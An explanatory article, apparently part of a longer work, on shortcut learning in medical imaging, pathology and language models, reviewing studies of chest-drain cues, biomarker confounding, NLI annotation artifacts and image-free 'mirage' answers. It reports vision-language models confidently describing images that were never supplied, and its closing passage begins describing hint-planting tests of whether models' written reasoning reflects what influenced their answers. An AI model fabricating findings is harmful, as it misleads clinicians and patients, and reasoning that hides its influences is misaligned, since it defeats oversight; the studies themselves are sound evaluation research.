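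Shortcuts could also explain some of the performance that survived in Spain, because patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam also worked well at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from detecting the disease. This estimate is rough, because the fact that networks can recognise sex doesn't show that the COVID-19 models used it, and the researchers didn't measure how much each surviving signal contributed. They published the journal version of the audit in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

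A later paper, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for shortcuts in the datasets themselves. It describes networks that each test whether a single property, such as sharpness or contrast, can distinguish positive from negative images. Both properties did so in COVIDx, an early open collection, but neither did in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three was BIMCV, which had supplied the Spanish positives in the COVID-19 audit. A dataset without these two shortcuts can therefore still introduce others when combined with negatives from elsewhere.

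Researchers still use merged collections. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, trained and tested COVID-19 classifiers on images from the same merged collection, which draws on many hospitals and countries. Their test therefore could not have revealed whether the classifiers relied on signs of where an image came from.

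### Newer models

Many recent models learn from X-rays paired with written reports instead of a fixed list of labels, but the drain problem persists. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested models that match images with text, and all but one detected pneumothorax better in X-rays with drains. The difference was between 0.09 and 0.30 on an adjusted measure of precision and recall.

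Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap in one such model. They trained probes to detect pneumothorax from its frozen image network, and the final probe had an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The smaller gap doesn't show that the newer model relies less on drains than CheXNet did, because Pedersen and colleagues also split the X-rays without pneumothorax by drain. A model that relies on drains can still have a high AUROC within each group, like the skin model that added three points for every ruler.

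Their drain labels were also unreliable. The drain labels for X-rays without pneumothorax came from another network, which marked 46% of them as having a drain. The researchers examined five images themselves and found that the network had missed a drain in three.

In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested four medical models and one general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL, all of which take an image and a question and reply in words. For each of seven findings in ChestX-ray14, they asked yes-or-no questions about 432 positive and 432 negative X-rays, so a model that always answered "no" would be right half the time. They repeated the pneumothorax test on a second dataset, in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax by hand.

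| Model | Accuracy, all findings | Pneumothoraces found, ChestX-ray14 | Pneumothoraces found, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 69.8% | 37.7% | 47.0% |
| Lingshu-7B | 62.0% | 67.1% | 86.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 53.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.8% | 0% | 0% |

The fifth model, MedVLM-R1, answered "no" to almost every question. MedGemma had the best average but missed most pneumothoraces, while HuatuoGPT and Qwen missed all of them and still wrote confident descriptions of healthy lungs. A larger MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, did better and found 56.5% of the cases in ChestX-ray14, but a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen found only 4.4%.

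The average obscured a failure here too, but Qwen did not fail by relying on drains as a shortcut. When Kale and Bajwa asked it about drains in 150 of the pneumothorax X-rays, it reported one in 52.7% of them. If it had treated a drain as a sign of pneumothorax, it would have found many of the cases.

To check whether the answers depended on the image at all, the researchers replaced each X-ray with one from another patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite. They compared how often this changed the answer with how often a slight rotation, a change of brightness and image compression did:

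grounding = P(answer changes after the swap) − P(answer changes after the slight edit)

Grounding was 0.42 for MedGemma and 0.46 for Lingshu, but below 0.1 for HuatuoGPT and Qwen. A model with high grounding uses the image, but the signal it uses may not be legitimate, because the second patient's X-ray may also differ in whether it shows a drain. In the second dataset, MedGemma found 54.9% of the large pneumothoraces and 39.6% of the small ones. We would expect this difference if it detected the air itself, but drains could also explain it, because doctors may drain large pneumothoraces more often.

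A linear probe could detect pneumothorax from the representations of the two models that never reported it. Kale and Bajwa conclude that these models encode the finding, though more weakly, and that something between the representation and the answer suppresses it. A probe can also learn to recognise drains, so the most informative test of that conclusion is how well the probe performs on patients without a drain.

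## Cancer slides, where the misleading signal is real biology

Most of the misleading signals in chest X-rays came from the hospital's scanners, metal markers and drains. In cancer slides, the misleading signal can be part of the tumour itself, in the same tissue a pathologist would examine.

After surgeons remove a tumour, a laboratory cuts thin slices of it and stains them purple and pink with haematoxylin and eosin. Pathologists diagnose the cancer from these slides. Choosing a drug often requires a further test for biomarkers, here meaning molecular properties of the tumour, such as a mutation in the gene BRAF. Many patients worldwide have no access to these tests because the equipment is expensive (Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*). Researchers therefore train models to predict biomarkers from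 the stained slides, using laboratory results as labels.

Biomarkers are often codependent, meaning one is more or less common in tumours that have another. In colorectal cancer, BRAF mutations often occur with microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which a tumour can't repair certain copying errors in its DNA, so short repeated sequences change in length. MSI has a recognisable appearance, including many immune cells inside the tumour and pools of mucus. Biomarkers can also depend on tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cancer looks under the microscope.

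### Predicting BRAF from MSI

Suppose 1,000 patients with colorectal cancer have the following test results:

| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 60 | 90 |
| No MSI | 40 | 810 |

A model that recognises MSI perfectly, but can't detect any effect of a BRAF mutation, could predict the mutation whenever it finds MSI. It would identify 60% of the mutated tumours and wrongly flag 10% of the others, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Its AUROC would be 0.5 among patients with MSI, and also among patients without it.

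Niehues, Quirke and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning*, using slides from a British trial of 2,190 patients.

| Biomarker | Patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BRAF | all | 0.82 |
| BRAF | with MSI | 0.73 |
| BRAF | without MSI | 0.66 |
| MSI | all | 0.94 |
| MSI | without BRAF mutation | 0.89 |
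| MSI | with BRAF mutation | 0.78 |

The researchers trained a new model within each subgroup. A model trained only on patients with MSI can't use MSI to predict BRAF, so the 0.73 suggests that the slides contain other information about the mutation, but it doesn't show how much of that information the original model used. The lower figures may partly reflect a shortage of examples, because only 120 patients in the trial had a known BRAF mutation. The 95% confidence interval for predicting BRAF in patients without MSI runs from 0.56 to 0.76.

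### Measuring dependence across four cancers

Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, looked for this problem in 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They first measured how strongly pairs of biomarkers depended on each other, using odds ratios. In the invented table above, the odds of a BRAF mutation are 60 to 90 with MSI and 40 to 810 without it:

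odds ratio = (60/90) / (40/810) = 13.5

A ratio of 1 would mean that the two biomarkers were independent, and a ratio below 1 that they tended to exclude each other. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a table at least this uneven if the biomarkers were independent. Dawood and colleagues corrected for the false positives that come from testing many pairs. They also analysed each collection of patients separately, since two biomarkers may be strongly related in one collection and hardly at all in another.

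They then took models trained to predict one biomarker and stratified the patients by another biomarker that depended on it, or by grade. AUROC for BRAF fell substantially when they stratified by MSI, and AUROC for MSI fell when they stratified by BRAF.

An AUROC from a small subgroup can be low by chance, so the researchers also used permutation tests. Such a test typically shuffles the patients' MSI results, recalculates the AUROC in the resulting groups, and repeats this many times. If only 1% of the shuffled groups have an AUROC as low as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test doesn't show whether the model relied on MSI or whether the cases in that subgroup were harder.

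### Grade as a shortcut and as a baseline

Dawood and colleagues trained models on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, and tested some of them on a second collection, CPTAC. Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* gives their results for two models that predicted mutations in the gene TP53 in endometrial cancer. One model predicted only TP53 mutations, while the other predicted several biomarkers at once.

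| Model | Patients | AUROC, TCGA | AUROC, CPTAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 only | all | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| TP53 only | high-grade | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Several biomarkers | all | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Several biomarkers | high-grade | 0.77 | 0.60 |

TP53 mutations were more frequent in high-grade tumours in TCGA but less frequent in high-grade tumours in CPTAC. A model that had learned to predict the mutations by recognising high-grade tumours would therefore do well on TCGA and badly on CPTAC.

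Another TP53 model had an AUROC of 0.70 on high-grade tumours in TCGA but only 0.36 on those in CPTAC, which is worse than guessing. Dawood and colleagues attribute the drop to the same change, but that can't be the whole explanation, because every tumour in this comparison was high-grade and AUROC doesn't depend on how common a mutation is. Either something else that varies among high-grade tumours is related to TP53 differently in the two collections, or the CPTAC group was too small to give a reliable figure.

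Stratifying by grade can remove a legitimate signal, just as matching on too much can. If a TP53 mutation itself makes tumour cells look more abnormal, it will tend to raise the grade, and a model that detects this effect will do worse among tumours of the same grade.

We can compare a model with a simple clinical baseline without deciding whether grade is a legitimate signal. If a pathologist's grade alone predicts the biomarker nearly as well as the model does, the model adds little, whatever signal it uses. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*, a press release about the study, reports that the models scored just over 80% on certain tasks, compared with about 75% for grade alone.

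Niehues and colleagues ran a similar comparison for colorectal cancer. Their baseline used only the patient's age and sex and the tumour's location.

| Biomarker | AUROC, clinical facts | AUROC, slide | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRAF, British patients | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| BRAF, German patients | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| MSI, British patients | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MSI, German patients | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

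The slide is clearly useful for predicting MSI. For BRAF, it is only slightly better than three or four facts from the patient's file, although the German result for the slide and those facts combined suggests that the slide adds some information. The slide model may have reached 0.82 by recognising MSI, which is related to both the patient's age and the tumour's location, so the similar scores don't show that it inferred either of them.

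### What the reviewers objected to

One reviewer asked whether the problem was specific to the models Dawood and colleagues had chosen. The researchers had used CLAM, which learns how much weight to give each patch of a slide, and SlideGraph, which represents a slide as a network of connected regions. In response, they added models that reuse the slide representations of TITAN, a general-purpose foundation model trained on 330,000 slides paired with pathologists' reports. These models also lost accuracy within subgroups, even when they predicted several biomarkers at once and could have learned how the biomarkers depend on each other.

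Another reviewer suspected that differences between patient populations explained the results. The researchers repeated the breast cancer analysis with 717 white patients, training separate models for each grade. The AUROC for oestrogen receptor status, which helps to determine whether hormone treatment will work, was 0.85 for all grades together and 0.66 for grade 1. Race therefore doesn't explain the drop. But each of these models had fewer training examples than the pooled one, and the same reviewer had asked whether small subgroups could limit performance. In other analyses, the researchers tested one fixed model in several subgroups, which avoids this problem.

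A third reviewer asked how accurate a model would have to be before it changed a patient's care. The researchers declined to name an AUROC, because the answer depends on how common the biomarker is and on the consequences of an error. They wrote that a model replacing a laboratory test would have to match it in every subgroup, in prospective studies at several hospitals. The journal accepted the revised paper after hearing back from only this reviewer, so the file doesn't show whether the other two found the answers convincing.

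### The same evidence, read differently

Gustav and colleagues had already examined these dependencies in colorectal cancer. They trained one model on 731 patients from three cohorts to predict many biomarkers, and tested it on 645 patients from two other cohorts. The AUROC was 0.93 for MSI, 0.78 for BRAF and 0.65 for KRAS, another gene that matters for treatment.

For each mutation, they then divided the test patients into four groups by whether the tumour had MSI and whether it had the mutation. The model tended to give high BRAF scores to tumours with MSI even when BRAF was normal, and low scores to BRAF-mutated tumours without MSI. The errors for KRAS went the other way, because KRAS mutations are less common in tumours with MSI. Among patients without MSI, the BRAF-mutated tumours, of which there were just 39, scored only slightly higher than the normal ones.

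Removing MSI from the model's prediction targets hardly changed its results for BRAF. In one cohort, the AUROC was 0.83 with MSI as a target and 0.82 without it. We should expect this if the model relies on the visible signs of MSI, which are still in the slides and still predict the BRAF label.

Attribution maps didn't separate the two biomarkers either. They mostly highlighted the tumour and rarely the pen marks that pathologists had left on many slides, which suggests the model wasn't relying on the marks. But for a tumour with MSI and normal BRAF, the model gave high scores for both biomarkers, and the two maps highlighted similar areas. A pathologist checking the BRAF map would have seen the relevant tissue highlighted even though the BRAF prediction was wrong.

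These findings agree closely with those of Dawood and colleagues, who nevertheless describe the models as learning "confounded signals". Gustav and colleagues call the appearance linked to MSI "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder", meaning that MSI and its accompanying mutations together produce the tumour's appearance. They may well be right about the biology, but a model that predicts BRAF mutations from that appearance will still be wrong about a tumour with MSI and normal BRAF.

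### Who gets tested first

Those errors matter if a hospital uses the prediction to choose treatment. Doctors treat tumours that have MSI with drugs such as pembrolizumab, which help the immune system attack the cancer. For the most common BRAF mutation, they use drugs that block BRAF and related proteins. In the table of 1,000 patients, a hospital that chose treatment by the MSI-only rule would give BRAF drugs to 90 patients without the mutation and withhold them from 40 who have it. Dawood and colleagues conclude that such models can't replace molecular tests.

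The same rule is useful for deciding whom to test first. Testing the 150 patients with MSI would find 60 of the 100 BRAF mutations, while testing 150 patients at random would find about 15. The laboratory confirms every positive prediction, so nobody receives the wrong drug. Gustav and colleagues recommend their model for such low-cost pre-screening, especially where money is short, and Dawood and colleagues accept this use with caution.

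But the 40 patients the rule misses are all patients without MSI. If the hospital eventually tests everyone, these patients only wait longer. If it tests only the patients the model flags, none of the 40 will ever be offered a BRAF drug.

Screening for MSI itself is easier to defend, because MSI causes the appearance the model relies on. Niehues and colleagues set a threshold meant to catch 95% of the British tumours with MSI. The model flagged 875 of 1,774 patients and missed nine of the 245 with MSI, so a hospital could have skipped about half its tests. At the same threshold, it missed almost one in ten of the German tumours with MSI. European regulators had approved a commercial MSI tool by then, but a hospital would still need to check the threshold on its own patients.

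### Laboratory signatures in slides

Slides also carry signals that have nothing to do with the tumour. Laboratories differ in how they preserve tissue, how long they stain it and which scanner they use. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise which hospital had submitted a slide to TCGA. The networks' average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six types of cancer. A model that used only clinical facts about the patients averaged 0.623, so differences between patients explain little of the networks' performance. Adjusting the slides' colours to match lowered the networks' AUROC, but it stayed above 0.85 for every cancer.

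To test whether other models benefited from these signatures, Howard and colleagues compared two ways of dividing TCGA for training and testing. Ordinary cross-validation splits the patients at random, so slides from the same hospital appear in both the training and test sets. Preserved-site cross-validation keeps all of a hospital's slides together and uses an optimisation procedure to group the hospitals so that each part has a similar share of positive cases. A model then can't benefit from learning that one hospital's stain goes with a particular biomarker.

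Of 56 features that models could predict under ordinary cross-validation, 51 had a lower AUROC when each hospital's slides were kept in the same fold, and 20 were no longer detectable. The AUROC for genetic ancestry in breast cancer fell from 0.798 to 0.507. Features with a visible basis in the tissue, such as tumour type and grade, mostly remained predictable.

Predictions of BRAF mutations and MSI in colorectal cancer also held up. This is good evidence that the models relied on biology rather than a laboratory's stain, but the BRAF models may have detected MSI instead of the mutation itself. MSI accompanies BRAF mutations at every hospital, much as drains accompany collapsed lungs, so neither this test nor external validation is likely to reveal that shortcut.

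A failure in this test can also mislead. The AUROC of Howard and colleagues' model for mutations in RNF43, another gene related to MSI, fell from 0.688 to 0.494. Yet Gustav and colleagues' model, trained on other cohorts, predicted RNF43 mutations in TCGA's colorectal slides with an AUROC of 0.80. The slides evidently contain a signal that predicts the mutation, most likely the appearance of MSI, and the first model failed to learn it. Howard and colleagues caution that results for rare mutations may vary by chance.

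### PathoROB and its robustness index

Many newer pathology models start from a foundation model, so a laboratory signature in its representations could affect every model built on it. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025), Kömen, de Jong and colleagues introduced the PathoROB benchmark to measure this. It contains three datasets with 28 biological classes, such as types of tissue or cancer, from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026).

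Its robustness index looks at which images a model represents as similar. For each image, the evaluator finds the nearest neighbours in the representation, leaving out images from the same physical source, and counts two kinds. SO is the number with the same biological class from a different centre, and OS the number with a different class from the same centre. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) gives the formula, with both counts added up over all images:

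robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

Suppose an image of a tumour has ten neighbours. Five share both its class and its centre and one shares neither, so these six don't count. Three show the same kind of tumour from other centres, and one shows healthy tissue from the same centre. The index for this image alone would be 3/4, or 0.75. A value of 1 means that every neighbour that counts shares the image's class but not its centre.

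*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 foundation models Kömen and colleagues tested scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692). The journal version of Kömen and colleagues' study, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), found deficits in all 20 and showed that these can cause serious diagnostic errors in models built on top. Correcting the representations reduced this risk but did not eliminate it.

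The index measures how strongly a representation emphasises biology relative to the medical centre, so a low value is a warning about models built on that representation. A high value would not rule out a model confusing BRAF with MSI, because both are biological.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports more encouraging results from testing seven models on soft tissue tumours while deliberately varying the stain and the scanner. Several foundation models, including TITAN, performed well despite these changes, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. This is compatible with the PathoROB results, because a classifier doesn't have to use everything its foundation model encodes.

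## Language models and models that read images with text

Text is much easier to edit than a cancer slide, where nobody can remove the signs of MSI without changing something else about the tumour. An evaluator can delete the word "never" from a sentence in seconds, and anyone who reads both versions can see what changed.

Auditing the data is harder for large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text, mostly from the web. Companies often keep these collections private, and even the public ones are too large for anyone to read. Evaluators therefore often can't check whether a cue predicted the label in training, or whether the training text included the test questions.

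### Answering from one sentence

Many early checks of language models used a task called natural language inference. The model receives two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To build large datasets, researchers paid online workers to write three second sentences for each first sentence, one per label.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. The classifier did far better than always choosing the most common label, even though the question makes no sense without the first sentence.

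| Test set | Second sentence only | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI, new kinds of text | 52.3% | 35.2% |

The workers had left cues in their writing. They often added a negation such as "nobody" or "never" to contradict a sentence, and a reason or a purpose to write a neutral one. They tended to write entailed sentences by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". They may have picked up some of these habits from the instructions, where the example of entailment mentioned animals outdoors. Poliak and colleagues found similar cues in several other datasets the same year.

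Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set by whether the one-sentence classifier had labelled each pair correctly. DIIN, one of the best models at the time, scored 93.4% on the pairs the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. But the pairs the classifier got wrong may be harder, just as cancers photographed without a ruler may be harder to recognise.

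Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this more directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took pairs that a classifier had labelled correctly from the second sentence alone and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct label changed. A model relying on the cue in the second sentence would keep its old answer, because that cue stayed the same. They found that a model trained on both sentences could use the new context and override the cue. However, they tested only one network on two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) compared models more broadly and found that some do rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

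### HANS and word overlap

A cue can also lie in the relation between the two sentences. If every word of the second sentence appears in the first, the second often follows from it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built the HANS test set to check whether models relied on this rule or on two narrower versions of it. They wrote 30 templates and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each. Each rule gives the wrong answer for half of the pairs that test it.

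BERT, then among the best language models, scored 84% on the MultiNLI test set after training on MultiNLI. It did much worse on the HANS examples where a rule gave the wrong answer.

| The model may assume entailment when the second sentence is | Example where this is wrong | BERT, rule correct | BERT, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
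| an unbroken run of words from the first | The doctor near the actor danced. The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Sentence difficulty can't explain the difference, because online workers were about equally accurate when the answer was entailment (75%) and when it wasn't (77%).

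The training data did little to steer BERT away from these rules. In MultiNLI, 2,158 pairs agree with the first rule and only 261 contradict it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% for all three rules. But BERT had partly learned the templates. When they left some types of sentence out of the added data, BERT transferred what it had learned to only some of those types.

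The problem persisted after BERT stopped being a leading model. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that its baseline models, trained on this task, labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs as entailment.

### Newer models without the nouns

By 2026, people mostly gave large language models instructions instead of training them on a particular dataset. A model used this way may be less likely to have learned the cues in MultiNLI, but its training data may have included the test itself, which has been on the web for years. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried to distinguish reliance on cues from memorisation of the test, using eight language models.

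They deleted all the nouns from the sentence pairs, which makes many of them difficult or impossible for a person to judge. Then they measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy on the full text − chance)

OLMo 3 7B scored 88.8% on the full text of MultiNLI and had an R of 68, which means it still got about 71% of the pairs right when the nouns were removed. Guessing would give 33%.

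Removing words can distort a model's predictions, much as a black rectangle in a photograph can. When the nouns were removed from MultiNLI pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them, and its raw accuracy implied an R of only 22. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all pairs before choosing the highest-scoring answer, which raised R to 49.

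The seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their advantage on MultiNLI. On ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models, these seven kept only 14% to 29%. The eighth model, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers and kept similar shares on both (43% and 38%), but the researchers tested it on only 400 pairs from each dataset.

OLMo's developers publish its training data, so the researchers could search it for the test sentences. They found 21% of the first sentences in MultiNLI and over 70% of the first texts in two of the three ANLI test sets. If memorisation explained the results, we would expect models to do better on ANLI, but they did not. The models with public weights also coped no better with missing words when the first text was in the searched data. The search covered data for an earlier version of OLMo and found only exact copies, so it is weak evidence about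 the other models.

Newly written test pairs gave better evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences that first appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write second sentences for them. Some of these second sentences followed the MultiNLI instructions, and others avoided the best-known cues. The table shows the range of R across the models.

| Words left in the text | MultiNLI style | Without the cues |
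|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50 to 75 | 37 to 57 |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42 to 59 | 62 to 74 |

No model could have memorised these pairs, but every model did better on the MultiNLI style when only the nouns were missing. The advantage reversed when the researchers kept only the nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "never", as we would expect if those words were the cues. Some of the differences are small (53 against 49 for DeepSeek), and the two kinds of second sentence also differed in length.

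This shows that the models can use the cues when little else remains, but not that they depend on the cues when given complete sentences. With the full text, all eight models were right on at least 93% of the pairs without cues.

### UNMASK: finding cues and editing them out

To find out whether a model uses a cue in ordinary sentences, an evaluator has to edit ordinary sentences. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both the search for cues and the editing. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, a similar network with stronger pretraining, after training both on MultiNLI. The procedure has five steps:

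1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training pairs without their labels and proposes surface cues. For each cue it writes a line of code that checks whether a pair contains it. This produced 625 candidates, or 172 after the researchers had removed duplicates and faulty code.
2. A statistical test keeps the cues that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another. The researchers selected the ten best by strength, frequency and precision.
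3. The model then labels pairs in which the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. If it relies on "never" as a sign of contradiction, it should wrongly predict contradiction more often for these pairs than for pairs without the cue.
4. GPT-4o rewrites some pairs to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. The code from step 1 confirms that the cue is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label.
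5. The evaluator measures how much the edit changes the model's probability for the label the cue suggests, which is the effect defined earlier with the sign reversed. A cue counts as used if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and chance is an unlikely explanation.

Step 3 uses a two-proportion test. Suppose the model wrongly predicts contradiction for 60 of 400 pairs with "never" (15%) and for 100 of 2,000 pairs without it (5%). The test divides the difference by the amount we would expect it to vary by chance:

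z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs, and p is the rate for all pairs combined, about 6.7%. The result is about 7.3, above the 2.3 needed for significance at the 1% level. But pairs with "never" may resemble contradictions in other ways, so the test doesn't show that the word itself caused the model's errors.

All ten cues passed this screening for both networks. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Five of the ten show the range of results:

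| Cue | Suggested label | Average change, points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | entailment | −15.0 | both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | −11.1 | both |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradiction | −7.9 | both |
| A word such as "there" or "is" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradiction | −6.8 | BERT |
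| A word such as "always" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | contradiction | −7.4 | neither |

The last cue had the strongest correlation with its label in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model doesn't necessarily use a cue just because it correlates strongly with a label. That is true in general, but this cue is a poor example because its test used only 27 pairs, compared with 421 for negation. The average change was nearly as large as for negation, which the edits did confirm, and the researchers estimate that a test this small had about a one in three chance of detecting such an effect.

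Errors in the edits could also produce false confirmations. When a person checked 50 of the edited pairs, five no longer clearly had the original label, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". If one edit in ten changes the correct label, the average probability a perfect model assigns to the old label could fall by as much as 10 points, well past the 3-point threshold.

A control experiment partly answers this objection. When the researchers removed words such as "terrible" and "excellent" from film reviews but kept each review's overall verdict, BERT's predictions changed by less than one point on average. So the editing doesn't always lower the probability, though a review's verdict is probably easier to preserve than a logical relation between two sentences. A better control would reword the sentence pairs just as heavily but leave the cue in place.

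Ravuru and Srivastava also tested models that detect toxic comments. The edits confirmed all ten cues, including words for religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations, most of which changed the probability by over 40 points. Mentioning one of these groups is a bad reason to call a comment toxic. But the largest change, about 67 points, came from insults such as "idiot", which many moderators would consider a legitimate signal. UNMASK misses any cue that a line of code can't detect, such as a writer's style.

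Finding the cues and editing the MultiNLI sentences cost less than $10 in fees for the language models.

### Answering questions about missing images

Evaluators can adapt the one-sentence test to a model that reads both images and text by withholding the image. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them to models with no image attached. According to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, they tested 12 models, and the preprint had not yet been peer-reviewed.

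On average, the leading models answered over 60% of the questions without mentioning that the image was missing or expressing any doubt. Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised that rate to 90–100% for most of them. When Asadi and colleagues asked which tissue a nonexistent slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. They call these descriptions mirages. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat apps than through their programming interfaces.

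They then gave four models the questions from six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, they report how many questions each model got right without the images, so we can calculate the percentages. The table gives the accuracy without images first, then the accuracy with them.

| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
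|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8%, 61.5% | 44.9%, 63.5% | 32.1%, 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9%, 65.5% | 49.2%, 65.9% | 37.9%, 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9%, 76.0% | 49.6%, 68.0% | 44.6%, 81.0% |

In Asadi and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images was smaller than its further gain from adding them on both medical benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. These results contradict their statement that accuracy without images always exceeded the further gain.

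They also report that the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without images, but this ratio includes correct guesses. On a yes-or-no benchmark, a model that scored 70% with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random. If we subtract chance first, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did, GPT-5.1 kept 57% of its advantage over chance on MicroVQA and Gemini 3 Pro kept 25%. These shares are smaller, but still large for questions that are supposed to require an image.

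### What the missing images reveal

These scores are mainly evidence about the benchmarks. A question may describe the patient's symptoms or include implausible wrong answers, and some test questions may have been in the training data. To test how well a model could score from text alone, Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that can't process images on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark. On held-out questions, it outscored all the leading image models they compared and beat radiologists by over 10% on average. Its developers released the original model about nine months before the benchmark appeared, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers before this training.

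The benchmark's questions therefore contain strong cues to the answers. But this doesn't show that GPT-5.1 or any other model uses those cues when it has the X-ray, just as a one-sentence classifier doesn't show what a model does with both sentences. In the table, adding the images raised accuracy by 17 to 40 points, so the models do use images for some questions.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that when an image is present, we can't recognise a mirage (an answer that came from the question rather than the image) from the output alone, because the answer looks the same either way. Replacing the image with one that calls for a different answer, as Kale and Bajwa did with chest X-rays, is a more direct test than removing it, and a harder one to pass. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method that stopped models from answering questions about blank images,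 though the models also declined some valid images. The remaining mirages occurred mostly when models were given genuine images of the right kind that weren't the ones the questions asked about.

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, and GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on those 240 with images. However, the method also removes good questions that a model happens to guess correctly. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right about 49% of the time, so the cleaning would discard almost half of a benchmark in which every question required the image. It also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, which could explain why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues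 accept that scores on a cleaned benchmark can only be used to compare the models used to clean it.

Benchmark designers often look for questions that a model can answer without the image by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. In 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did worse with this instruction than when Asadi and colleagues left out the image without telling it. They suspect that the model reasons differently when it behaves as if it had an image. The instruction may also just make the model more cautious. In either case, designers who ask for guesses will probably miss some of the questions a model can answer from text.

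### Can a model's explanation serve as a check?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text reliably included everything that influenced the answer, an evaluator could find shortcuts by reading it. Researchers test this by planting a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
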